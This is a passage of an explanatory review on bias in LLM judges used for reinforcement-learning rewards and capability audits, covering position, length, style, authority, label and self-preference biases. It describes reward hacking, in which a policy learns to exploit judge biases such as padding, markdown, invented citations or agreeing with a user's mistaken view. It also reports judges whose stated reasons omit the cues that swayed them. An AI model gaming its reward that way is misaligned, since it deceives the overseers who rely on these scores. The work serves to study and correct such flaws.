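# Judge bias in reinforcement learning rewards and capability audits

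## What judge models do in training and in auditing

A judge model is an AI system that grades what another AI system has written. Most judges are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to read a question and an answer and return a score. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and a judge may also be called a "grader", "autorater" or "evaluator". AI developers use judges in training, where the scores determine which kinds of answer a model will give more often afterwards. Developers and outside testers also use them in capability audits, which measure what a trained or released model can do. A judge that errs in a consistent direction skews the model's behavior in training and the measurement of its abilities in an audit.

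### Tasks without an answer key

A program can score some answers without a judge model, by comparing the result of a sum with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring tools that the company offers its customers and is now withdrawing, describes a checker that returns 1 if the model's text matches a reference text and 0 otherwise. Such checks take little compute but are literal, so exact matching rejects "It's Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

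Much of what people ask language models to write has no answer key, such as a letter of condolence or a plain-language summary of a lease. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call these non-verifiable domains, because nobody can check the quality of the output directly. People can still grade the answers, but training needs a great many grades. In the paper's experiments, a training run had up to 1,200 steps, with a batch of 1,024 at each step, and took about 120 hours. Human graders would have had to score at least 10,000 answers an hour for five days without a break. Judge models did the grading instead, on four multi-processor servers, the same number that the training used.

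Besides volume, another reason for the switch from human graders to judge models is that human graders often disagree about complex reasoning or code (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*). Their disagreement limits how much a model can learn from their verdicts.

### The forms of judging

The simplest judge scores one response at a time. Liu and colleagues had their judges give whole-number scores from 0 to 9, under rules that stressed precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. For example, if a prompt asked a model to explain to a patient why antibiotics do not cure a cold, a clear but slightly wordy answer might get a 7.

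A judge can instead read two explanations and pick the better one. It then doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means, but comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 judgements, rather than the eight needed to score each one separately. Liu and colleagues mostly used single scores in training because they require fewer judgements.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. For the antibiotics prompt, the criteria might be that the answer names viruses as the cause of colds, mentions side effects, and is clear enough for a patient without medical training to follow. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the decisions into one number, so an answer that meets two of the three might score 0.67. Rubrics let developers extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that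 they also make the training signal depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

When a question has a known correct answer that can be worded in different ways, the judge can compare the model's answer with that reference. Under the example prompt in OpenAI's guide, the judge should give 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise. A judge that applied this literally would give a correct paraphrase only 0.5, so a judge can be systematically wrong even when it follows its instructions.

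The last form, the reward model, is trained to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single number, without a written verdict or reasons. Its makers collect pairs of answers with a record of which one people (or another AI model) preferred, then adjust the reward model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. For the antibiotics explanation, it might output 1.83. Its standards are in its learned parameters, so nobody can simply read or edit them. For simplicity, Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for both reward models and prompted judges.

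### One answer, two routes

Suppose now that a model has written its explanation about antibiotics and the judge has given it a 7.

In training, the judge's scores are used for reinforcement learning, which improves a model by letting it try, scoring the attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, perhaps eight, and the judge scores them all. If the average score is 5, an explanation that scored 7 did well. The training procedure then changes the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that text like the 7 becomes slightly more probable and text like the 3s and 4s slightly less so. The 7 has this lasting effect on the weights even if nobody ever looks at it. One common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO),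 uses this comparison with the group's average. The process repeats with new prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes it as one of gradual changes, "sampling many answers and choosing the best ones", and warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve this way, since there is nothing to reinforce.

In an audit, testers record the same 7 in a results file and leave the model unchanged. They average it with the scores for a few hundred other prompts and report, say, 6.8. A customer may compare that figure with a competitor's 6.3, and a developer may check it against a threshold before deciding whether to release the model. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union have written guidance for this kind of testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their *Automated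 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends language-model judges with detailed rubrics where a program cannot verify the answers. It also recommends applying the same criteria and the same judge to every model compared, and checking the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

Training and auditing can use the same judge model with the same prompt. OpenAI built its graders for both purposes, so that a customer could train a model with a grader and then test the model with the same one.

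### Quality, bias and noise

A score of 7 is not a direct reading of how good the explanation is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score can be split into true quality, bias and noise. True quality is how well the answer does the task. Bias is a systematic difference between the score and true quality, tied to some feature of the answer, its source or the question. Noise is random variation. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, the judge tends to add 1.5 points to answers of that length, and chance adds another 0.5. The judge's score is then 7.

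Scoring the same explanation many times reduces noise but not bias. The chance part of the score may be −0.3 on one repeat and 0.1 on another, and over many repeats it averages towards zero. If the repeats are independent, the typical error from noise shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred scorings cut it to a tenth. The 1.5 points for length appear every time, so averaging doesn't remove them, however many repeats there are.

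Developers can remove some noise without having the judge score the same answer repeatedly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each possible score by the probability their judge assigned to it and added up the results, rather than using the single digit the judge output. A judge split 60 to 40 between a 6 and a 7 thus yields 6.4. They wanted a finer-grained reward, but the calculation also averages out the random choice of the final digit. It does not reduce the judge's bias.

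Wang and colleagues' equation simplifies bias by treating it as a property of the answer alone, but a judge may also score one kind of question more harshly or one model's output more generously. The harder problem is that we can observe only the left-hand side of the equation. For a sum, the answer key supplies the true quality. For the antibiotics explanation, no instrument can measure it, and every substitute has its own errors. Qualified people are the usual standard, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-research papers that used human evaluation and found that only around half included the graders' guidelines, or justified the qualities they graded. Without those details, a reader cannot tell exactly what the human score measured.

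Experimenters therefore often choose a stand-in for quality. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge of models trained with smaller judges. Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge's score and used the original score as their reference for quality. Both designs make it possible to measure the gap between reward and reference, a major advantage over ordinary training. But each reference is still a judge's score, with whatever biases that judge has.

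Outside such experiments, a developer who sees the average reward rise from 5 to 7 cannot tell from the reward alone whether the answers improved or the bias term grew.

### Reading a bias and searching for it

Averaging scores over many prompts removes most of the noise from an audit, leaving the average quality plus the average bias. Suppose model A's answers deserve an average of 5.5, but the judge adds 1.0 point because they are long, while model B's answers deserve 5.8 and the judge adds 0.2. A scores 6.5 and B scores 6.0, so the audit ranks the worse model first. If the judge had added the same amount to both, the ranking would have been right, though both scores would still have been too high. In either case, the audit doesn't change the models, so repeating it doesn't make model A's answers longer.

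Training changes the answers. Among the eight explanations, one might deserve a 5 and get 1.5 extra points for length, for a total of 6.5, while a shorter one deserves a 6 and gets a 6. The training procedure uses only the totals, so it reinforces the longer answer. On similar prompts afterward, more of the policy's attempts are long, and some are even longer than before and gain the most from the bias. This happens only when the bias varies between attempts, because a bias that affects every score equally doesn't change which attempts are reinforced. Training keeps pushing the policy toward answers that benefit from the bias for as long as this raises the score more than improving the answer does, even though nobody asked for such answers and nobody may know the bias is there.

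When the search succeeds, the result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but true quality does not. Wang and colleagues use their equation to define it as a period of training in which the average bias term rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. OpenAI gives its customers a practical test, which is to check whether the model scores well with the grader but badly with human experts.

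Even a small judge bias can matter a great deal in training. A half-point bias toward a rare type of answer barely changes an audit's average score because it affects few answers, but training can make those answers more common.

### From MT-Bench to routine use

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which tested whether language models could replace people in comparing chatbots. They collected preferences from 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and from thousands of members of the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Strong judge models agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

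The agreement Zheng and colleagues found between judge models and humans did much to make judges respectable, but it is easy to read too much into it. Up to a fifth of the verdicts still differed from the human ones, and the agreement rate does not show whether those differences were scattered or concentrated in one kind of answer. Zheng and colleagues also reported that judges favoured some answers for their position, length or source. In their test, the judge read answers that already existed, as it would in an audit but not in a training run.

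*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. The share using a language-model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% of papers over the period studied, so judges are now more common. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a smaller survey that runs into 2026, found a similar gap. Of 61 papers on uncertainty in text generation that relied on automated judges of any kind, 14 validated the judge against human verdicts.

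Medical researchers also use language models as judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 such studies. Of these, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges, so any bias those models share could affect more than half of the studies.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek computes rewards. For tasks that are easy to check, simple rules and test cases can supply the reward. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the reward models used in earlier methods, which were built from large amounts of human grading, with a judge that works from rubrics. The judge is the policy itself, so the same network writes and grades the answers, and training improves it at both. To compare the finished model with a rival from Anthropic on 30 open-ended office tasks, DeepSeek used human graders who did not know which model had written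 each response. It explained that automated metrics usually miss the nuances of a good response.

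## Judge biases and how they are measured

An experimenter can measure a judge's bias without knowing how good an answer is. The usual method is to make two versions of the same answer that differ in one feature that shouldn't count, such as layout, and give both to the judge. If the change leaves true quality alone, the difference between the two scores, averaged over many such pairs, is the effect of the feature. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias in this way. For any change T that preserves an answer's facts and logic, an unbiased judge satisfies

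E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where x is the text the judge reads, s is its score and E is the average over many cases.

Finding a transformation T that preserves quality is hard. Reversing the order of two answers leaves their text unchanged, but lengthening an answer changes how it reads, and an author's name may be useful information for the judge. Position bias is therefore much easier to establish than length bias or bias toward particular authors.

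### Order of presentation

When comparing two answers, a judge with position bias favors whichever is in a particular slot. To detect this, experimenters ask for the verdict twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge that chooses by content will pick the same answer both times, while one that favors the first slot will pick a different answer after the swap.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a slot. Its judges choose from five verdicts, ranging from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the first slot. Let q be the judge's preference for a candidate answer and b its preference for slot A. The verdict is q + b when the candidate is in slot A and −q + b when it is in slot B, because preferring the candidate then favors slot B. Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their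 sum gives b. For example, verdicts of +2 and 0 give q = 1 and b = 1, so the judge prefers both the candidate and the first slot. A DeepSeek judge in the paper had an average b of −0.33, a small preference for the second slot.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges released up to March 2026, as they report in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first slot half the time, and they took the distance from one half as the position bias. It ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. A bias of 0.192 means that the judge favored one slot in about 69% of its verdicts. The stronger models usually did better, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still scored 0.083. (The researchers had switched off its reasoning, which might have helped.)

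A judge can have an average position bias of zero even when the order decides many of its verdicts, because it may lean toward the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted the verdicts that changed when they reversed the order. GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 0.047, but it changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on another test set, the share of changed verdicts fell from 32% for a very small judge to between 12% and 15% for several much stronger ones.

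*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), reports much lower figures. It compares nine strategies for reducing bias in five judges, after first measuring the judges with a minimal prompt and no correction. In most of the test pairs, the two answers were meant to be equally good, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score, which runs from −1 to +1, is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the other answer. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10 and calls 10 ties, its length bias is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. A score of 0 can mean that the judge always called a tie or that its preferences split evenly.

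Soumik measured position bias by putting the same text in both slots, and none of the five judges scored above 0.04. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.125 in tests by Norman and colleagues. The gap is wider than it looks because the scale used by Norman and colleagues stops at 0.5. Without ties, their 0.125 means a split of 62.5% to 37.5%, which is 0.25 on Soumik's scale.

The likely explanation is that a judge can see when two texts are identical and call a tie, a shortcut it doesn't have when two different answers are similar in quality. Soumik's results on ordinary answers fit this explanation. GPT-4o called ties on 4% of 400 MT-Bench pairs when asked once, but the figure rose to 21% when Soumik asked in both orders and counted any disagreement as a tie. A little of that increase could be random variation between calls, but the result for identical texts doesn't show that order has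 stopped mattering.

Averaging the two orders cancels a judge's bias toward one slot, but it also makes the judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. A judge that nearly always picks the first slot will give each answer one vote, as if it could hardly tell them apart. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that, for two answers close in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of 1 − D², where D is the difference between its chances of picking the first and second slots when the answers are equally good. If those chances are 80% and 20%, D is 0.6 and the factor is 0.64, so the judge's sensitivity appears 36% lower than it is.

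None of this applies to a judge that reads one answer at a time, as most reward models do, because there is no order of answers to influence it.

### Length

Experimenters isolate the effect of length by adding words without adding content. Soumik had a language model expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) tended to prefer the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter version (−0.12).

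The direction of length bias therefore seems to differ between models, though the evidence for a real preference for brevity is thin. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts, which could be due to chance. Also, in 16 of the pairs, the model's "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik's first analysis assumed the expansion was always longer, so it got these pairs backwards. The corrected analysis uses the actual lengths, but the longer text in those 16 pairs is the original answer, so the test doesn't measure only a preference for padding.

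A second test checked whether the judges simply preferred longer answers. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version of each really was more complete. The five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so even those that didn't reward padding could recognize useful detail.

Norman and colleagues' results seem to contradict the first result, but the two tests measure different effects of length. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011, where 1 would mean that length fully predicted the verdict. For Llama 3.3 70B, the judge that favored length most in Soumik's test, it was 0.0011. These correlations come from ordinary answers that also differ in accuracy, tone and much else, while in the expansion test length is meant to be the only important difference. A judge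 may give length little weight when answers differ in many ways and still use it to choose between two answers with the same content. Norman and colleagues warn that their result covers a single set of instructions and doesn't mean that length bias has gone away.

Length may also make a worse answer win. To test this, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. They had a language model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one while trying to keep everything else the same. The share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 66% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the same measure for 12 kinds of bias.

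### Formatting and style

Chatbots often format their answers with markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. To measure style bias, Soumik presented the same content in markdown and in plain paragraphs, and reversed the order of every pair so that position could not explain the result. Style bias was the largest bias measured for four of the five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.76), Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.72), Claude Sonnet 4 (+0.68) and GPT-4o (+0.10). Llama 3.3 70B had a style bias of +0.40 and a slightly higher length bias.

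These scores measure how strongly formatting sways a judge when answers differ in little else, but not how large a difference in quality it can outweigh. When Zhou and colleagues gave the worse answer the attractive formatting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 22% of its correct verdicts and o4-mini lost 14%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, lost between 20% and 22%. Formatting can outweigh a real difference in quality, but it does so much less often than a score like +0.76 might suggest.

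Giving the judge a reference answer can introduce a different style bias. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, rewrote answers in the reference's style without changing the quality of their content. The judges tended to favor answers that resembled the reference, especially in mathematics, where they seemed to treat phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" as good reasoning. References still helped on ordinary answers, raising one DeepSeek judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. But when the researchers rewrote the weaker answers to exploit the reference, providing it lowered that judge's accuracy by 1.7 points.

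### Authority, majority opinion and the user's view

Some cues that bias a judge are outside the answers. Zhou and colleagues, for example, left both answers unchanged but told the judge that 90% of people preferred the second, when the first was better. With this claim added, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 20% of its correct verdicts and o4-mini lost 9%.

Other cues are part of the answer. The researchers gave the worse answer invented citations, or had it agree with a mistaken opinion that the user had stated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 3% of its correct verdicts to the citations and 8% to the agreement, while o4-mini lost 6% and 15%. Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge, lost 63% to the citations. So a judge can resist one cue and still be vulnerable to another, and training a model as a judge doesn't guarantee resistance. The difference between the two kinds of cue matters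 in practice because a policy in training can learn to write citations or flatter the user, but it usually can't control what else the judge reads.

Author labels can also shift scores. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave current judges human-written documents and changed only the author label in the filename. The largest difference for any one document was 0.85 points for a Claude Sonnet judge, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.39 for a judge called Sol. The Sonnet judge's average scores for its best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart, so the label shifted one document's score by almost half that range. The average effects were smaller and didn't always go in the same direction. Some judges gave lower scores to documents labelled as AI-written, while Anthropic's judge gave them higher scores on average.

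### Do judges mention what moved them?

Judges often explain their verdicts, and Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether these explanations reveal the judges' biases. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, with made-up labels attached. The labels might, for example, date one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. Each judge chose the better response and gave a reason, then did so again with the labels swapped.

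The researchers call their main result the verdict shift rate. They define it as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the change in how often the judge picks the first response. If a judge picks the first response 65% of the time when it has the newer date and 35% when it has the older one, the reported shift is 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so more than 30% of verdicts could have flipped.

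GPT-4o shifted toward the newer date by 30 points on factual answers and 16 on creative texts. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts. Neither judge mentioned the date in any explanation. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated also had large effects, up to 74 points for Qwen3-235B on creative texts, where it mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most about 6 points, in no consistent direction.

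Reading the explanations would also have produced false alarms. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. It mentioned the date labels in 57% of explanations, and swapping them shifted its choices by 32 points. An auditor therefore has to swap a label to find out whether it affects the judge's choices.

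### When the measurement misleads

Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were right before the change, to separate bias from ordinary error. A judge that can't do the arithmetic will prefer a wrong sum whatever its formatting. But a judge can also lose correct verdicts through random variation, so it helps to check how many wrong verdicts became right. Over all 12 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, which is strong evidence of bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. It lost 10% of its correct verdicts, but its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. Most of its changes probably had a cause other than bias, such as noise or accidental changes to the answers during rewriting.

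The researchers tried to remove such accidents by having Gemini 2.5 Pro check most of the rewritten pairs. They discarded any pair on which it no longer agreed with the human preference. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a judge, so if better formatting led it to disagree, the pair was discarded even if the rewriting had gone as intended. Soumik found that this model had the strongest style bias of the five judges tested. The remaining pairs may therefore understate the effect of formatting, particularly on judges with similar biases.

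Repeating a test doesn't solve these problems, because a judge can make the same biased choices each time. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest position bias and also the highest agreement with itself when they repeated the same questions (0.992 out of 1).

Rating scales can also produce an apparent bias because they have a top and a bottom. This matters especially in a difference-in-differences audit, which measures how much a change raises one group's scores and subtracts how much it raises another's. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a judge rewards headings equally in answers from models A and B. The judge would add 2 points for headings to any answer, but its scale stops at 10.

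| | Without headings | With headings | Measured bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 10 (would be 11) | 1 |
| Model B | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The judge gives both models the same 2-point bonus for headings, but the scale's ceiling cuts off half of model A's. The difference in differences is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, and the judge appears to treat A's headings less generously. Testing a thousand more answers like these would give the same −1 with greater confidence. The ceiling can also hide a real bias, because the table would look the same if the judge's bonus for model A were 5 points.

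The same thing can happen when experimenters swap the order of two answers. Suppose a judge strongly prefers the candidate (q = 2) and leans toward the first slot (b = 1). Its verdict should be +3 when the candidate comes first and −1 when it comes second, but the scale stops at +2, so the +3 is recorded as +2. The formula then gives a slot bias of 0.5, half the real value. *The Format is the Filter* warns of this distortion near the ends of its scale.

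*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, had a similar problem at the bottom of a scale. It compares scores for conversations that invite such attachment with scores for control conversations. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289, while a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, gave them an average of 1.207. The higher control scores made the measured effects smaller, and for Anthropic's Claude models the effects became negative. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so the ranking was much more reliable than the size of the effects.

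A score near the end of a scale doesn't prove that the scale caused the result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines what happens when a judge sees an earlier score before giving its own rating out of 5. Ratings tended to fall, and those that started near 5 fell further, as a ceiling effect would predict. But ratings that started further from the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling alone couldn't explain the drop. Auditors can run the same check on answers whose ratings have room to move in both directions.

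The steps on a scale may also be unequal. Going from 9 to 10 may take a much bigger improvement than going from 5 to 6. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a statistical model that estimates the size of each step and how strict each judge is. But if every answer gets a 10, no model can estimate how much higher the scores would have gone on a longer scale.

### When is a preference a bias?

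Features like formatting sometimes should count, though we have mostly assumed so far that they shouldn't. Headings may make a summary of a lease easier to use, while bullet points would make a letter of condolence worse. A judge that prefers headings in the lease summary may therefore be right. Its preference becomes a bias when it is stronger or weaker than that of competent readers for that kind of task.

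In a small test of this difference, Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs in markdown and plain prose. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and called a few ties. On the bias scale, the human choices score 0.57 − 0.43 = +0.14. GPT-4o scored +0.13 on these pairs, so it had almost no style bias relative to the human choices.

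Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the margin of error on the human figure was about 13 percentage points, and even if readers preferred markdown 70% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would be well above theirs.

The judges' preferences also depended on the subject:

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
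|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons, so small differences mean little. But the pattern is roughly what we'd expect if structure helps readers more with a calculation than with a story. Some of the +1.00 for mathematics may therefore reflect good judgment. We can't tell how much, because the human comparison gives only one overall figure.

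*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) shows that correcting scores for length can make a good judge worse. The correction subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. If longer answers score higher because they cover more of the question, this takes away points they earned. The corrected scores no longer depend on length, so the correction appears to have worked.

Across all the labels that Marioriyad and colleagues tested, including those for author and date, the average shift was larger for creative texts (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points). If the judges had been using the labels as sensible evidence about accuracy, we would expect the opposite. A reader might reasonably trust a 2025 answer about medicine more than one from 1950, but it is harder to see why a date should matter for a short story that the judge has read in full.

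## Whether judges favour their own model family

Judge models often grade text that they or closely related models wrote, as DeepSeek's V4 did in training. A judge has a self-preference if it scores its own output, or its model family's, higher than equally good output from other models. Self-preference is hard to measure mainly because it requires establishing that the outputs are equally good.

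If a judge compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's and picks its own 70 times, it may be biased toward its own writing, its answers may be better, or it may miss its own mistakes. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write that 1900 was one and later mark that answer correct. It would also accept the same mistake from a rival, so this isn't favouritism. But the judge's own answers benefit most, because the mistakes in them are the ones it doesn't detect.

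Knowing which answers are really better only partly shows whether a judge favours itself. Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 60 of the 100 pairs. It picks its own answer in 54 of those and in 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70. That is only 10 more than it should pick, because the 16 pairs it wrongly awarded to itself are partly offset by the 6 it wrongly awarded to its rival. Because these errors partly cancel out, several studies look only at the pairs where the rival's answer is better. In this example, the judge wrongly chose its own answer in 16 of those 40 pairs, or 40%. To call that self-preference, we need to know how often the judge would have chosen a worse answer that it didn't write. The studies disagree partly because they make that comparison in different ways.

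### Errors on its own answers and on other models'

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared each judge's false-accept rate on its own output with its rate on the output of unrelated models. Let F(J, G) be the share of the criteria failed by model G's answers that judge J marks as met. The self-preference ratio is then

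R_self(J) = F(J, J) / average of F(J, G) over unrelated models G

A ratio of 1 means equal leniency. A judge that accepts 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. For the family version, the numerator is the average of F(J, G) over the judge's relatives, excluding the judge itself.

Twelve models served as both judges and writers on two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench tests whether code works. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 given the margins of error. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios ranged from 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B to 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5, with 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B.

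GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges despite its ratio of 20, giving the right verdict on 97% of the code tests. When a judge rarely accepts other models' failures, even a modest false-accept rate on its own answers gives a large ratio. For example, false-accept rates of 2% on its own answers and 0.1% on other models' answers would also give a ratio of 20.

Difficulty could also raise the ratio, because a strong model fails mostly on hard problems, where any judge is likely to miss the error. Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them and recalculated the ratios within each group. Difficulty explained some of the large ratios but not GPT-5's, which was still about 14 in the hardest group and 15 in the next. GPT-5's ratio fell to 7 and then 0 in the two easier groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B was only 1.1 in the hardest group, so its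 apparent self-preference nearly disappeared there.

Grouping answers by how hard they were for all the judges doesn't remove mistakes that only one judge makes. For example, if GPT-5 misread a programming task when it wrote the code, it may misread the task the same way when it judges that code.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked an answer against criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer beside it.

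### A baseline for the judge's competence

In January 2026, a paper proposed a way to separate favoritism from poor judgment on particular questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, started with questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured the probability that the judge would vote for this answer over a better one. Then they replaced it with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured the probability again. The difference is

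Δ = P(J votes for its own bad answer) − P(J votes for another model's bad answer)

where the better answer is the same both times. If a question is so hard that the judge gives either bad answer a 45% chance, Δ is zero. The older measure would have counted the whole 45% as self-preference.

The researchers applied this baseline to the experiments of four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. In about half of the experiments, the remainder was not statistically significant.

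How far to discount a reported self-preference depends on how crude the original measure was, so it would be a mistake to discount every result by 90%. A judge that flipped a coin would vote for its own bad answers half the time, which the original measure would record as a self-preference of 50%. The new baseline would remove all of it. The ratio used by Pombal and colleagues already includes much of this correction, because it compares a judge's own failures with other models'.

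The remaining preference was also uneven. This table shows results for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The figures for other models' answers are the reported preference minus the reported difference.

| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Chance of voting for its own wrong answer | Chance of voting for other models' wrong answers | Difference (points) | Questions |
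|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 | 173 |
| 7 | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 | 111 |
| 14 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 70 |
| 32 | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 66 |
| 72 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |

The largest Qwen model was about 1.45 times as likely to vote for its own wrong answer as for another model's, similar to some of the ratios in the study by Pombal and colleagues. Some judges instead favoured other models' answers. When comparing summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

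The remaining difference doesn't by itself prove favoritism. Two wrong answers can reach different conclusions, and a judge may prefer its own because it agrees with the conclusion. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so agreement on the conclusion can't be the whole explanation. The judge may still be responding to familiar wording or reasoning.

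### Answers of equal quality

Most open-ended questions have no wrong answers to count. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two separate judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The study's measure of self-preference is

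β(J) = ρ(J) − ρ₀(J)

where ρ(J) is the share of these pairs in which judge J chose its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ₀(J), comes from equal-quality pairs written by two other models, and is the share in which the judge chose a designated one of the two both times.

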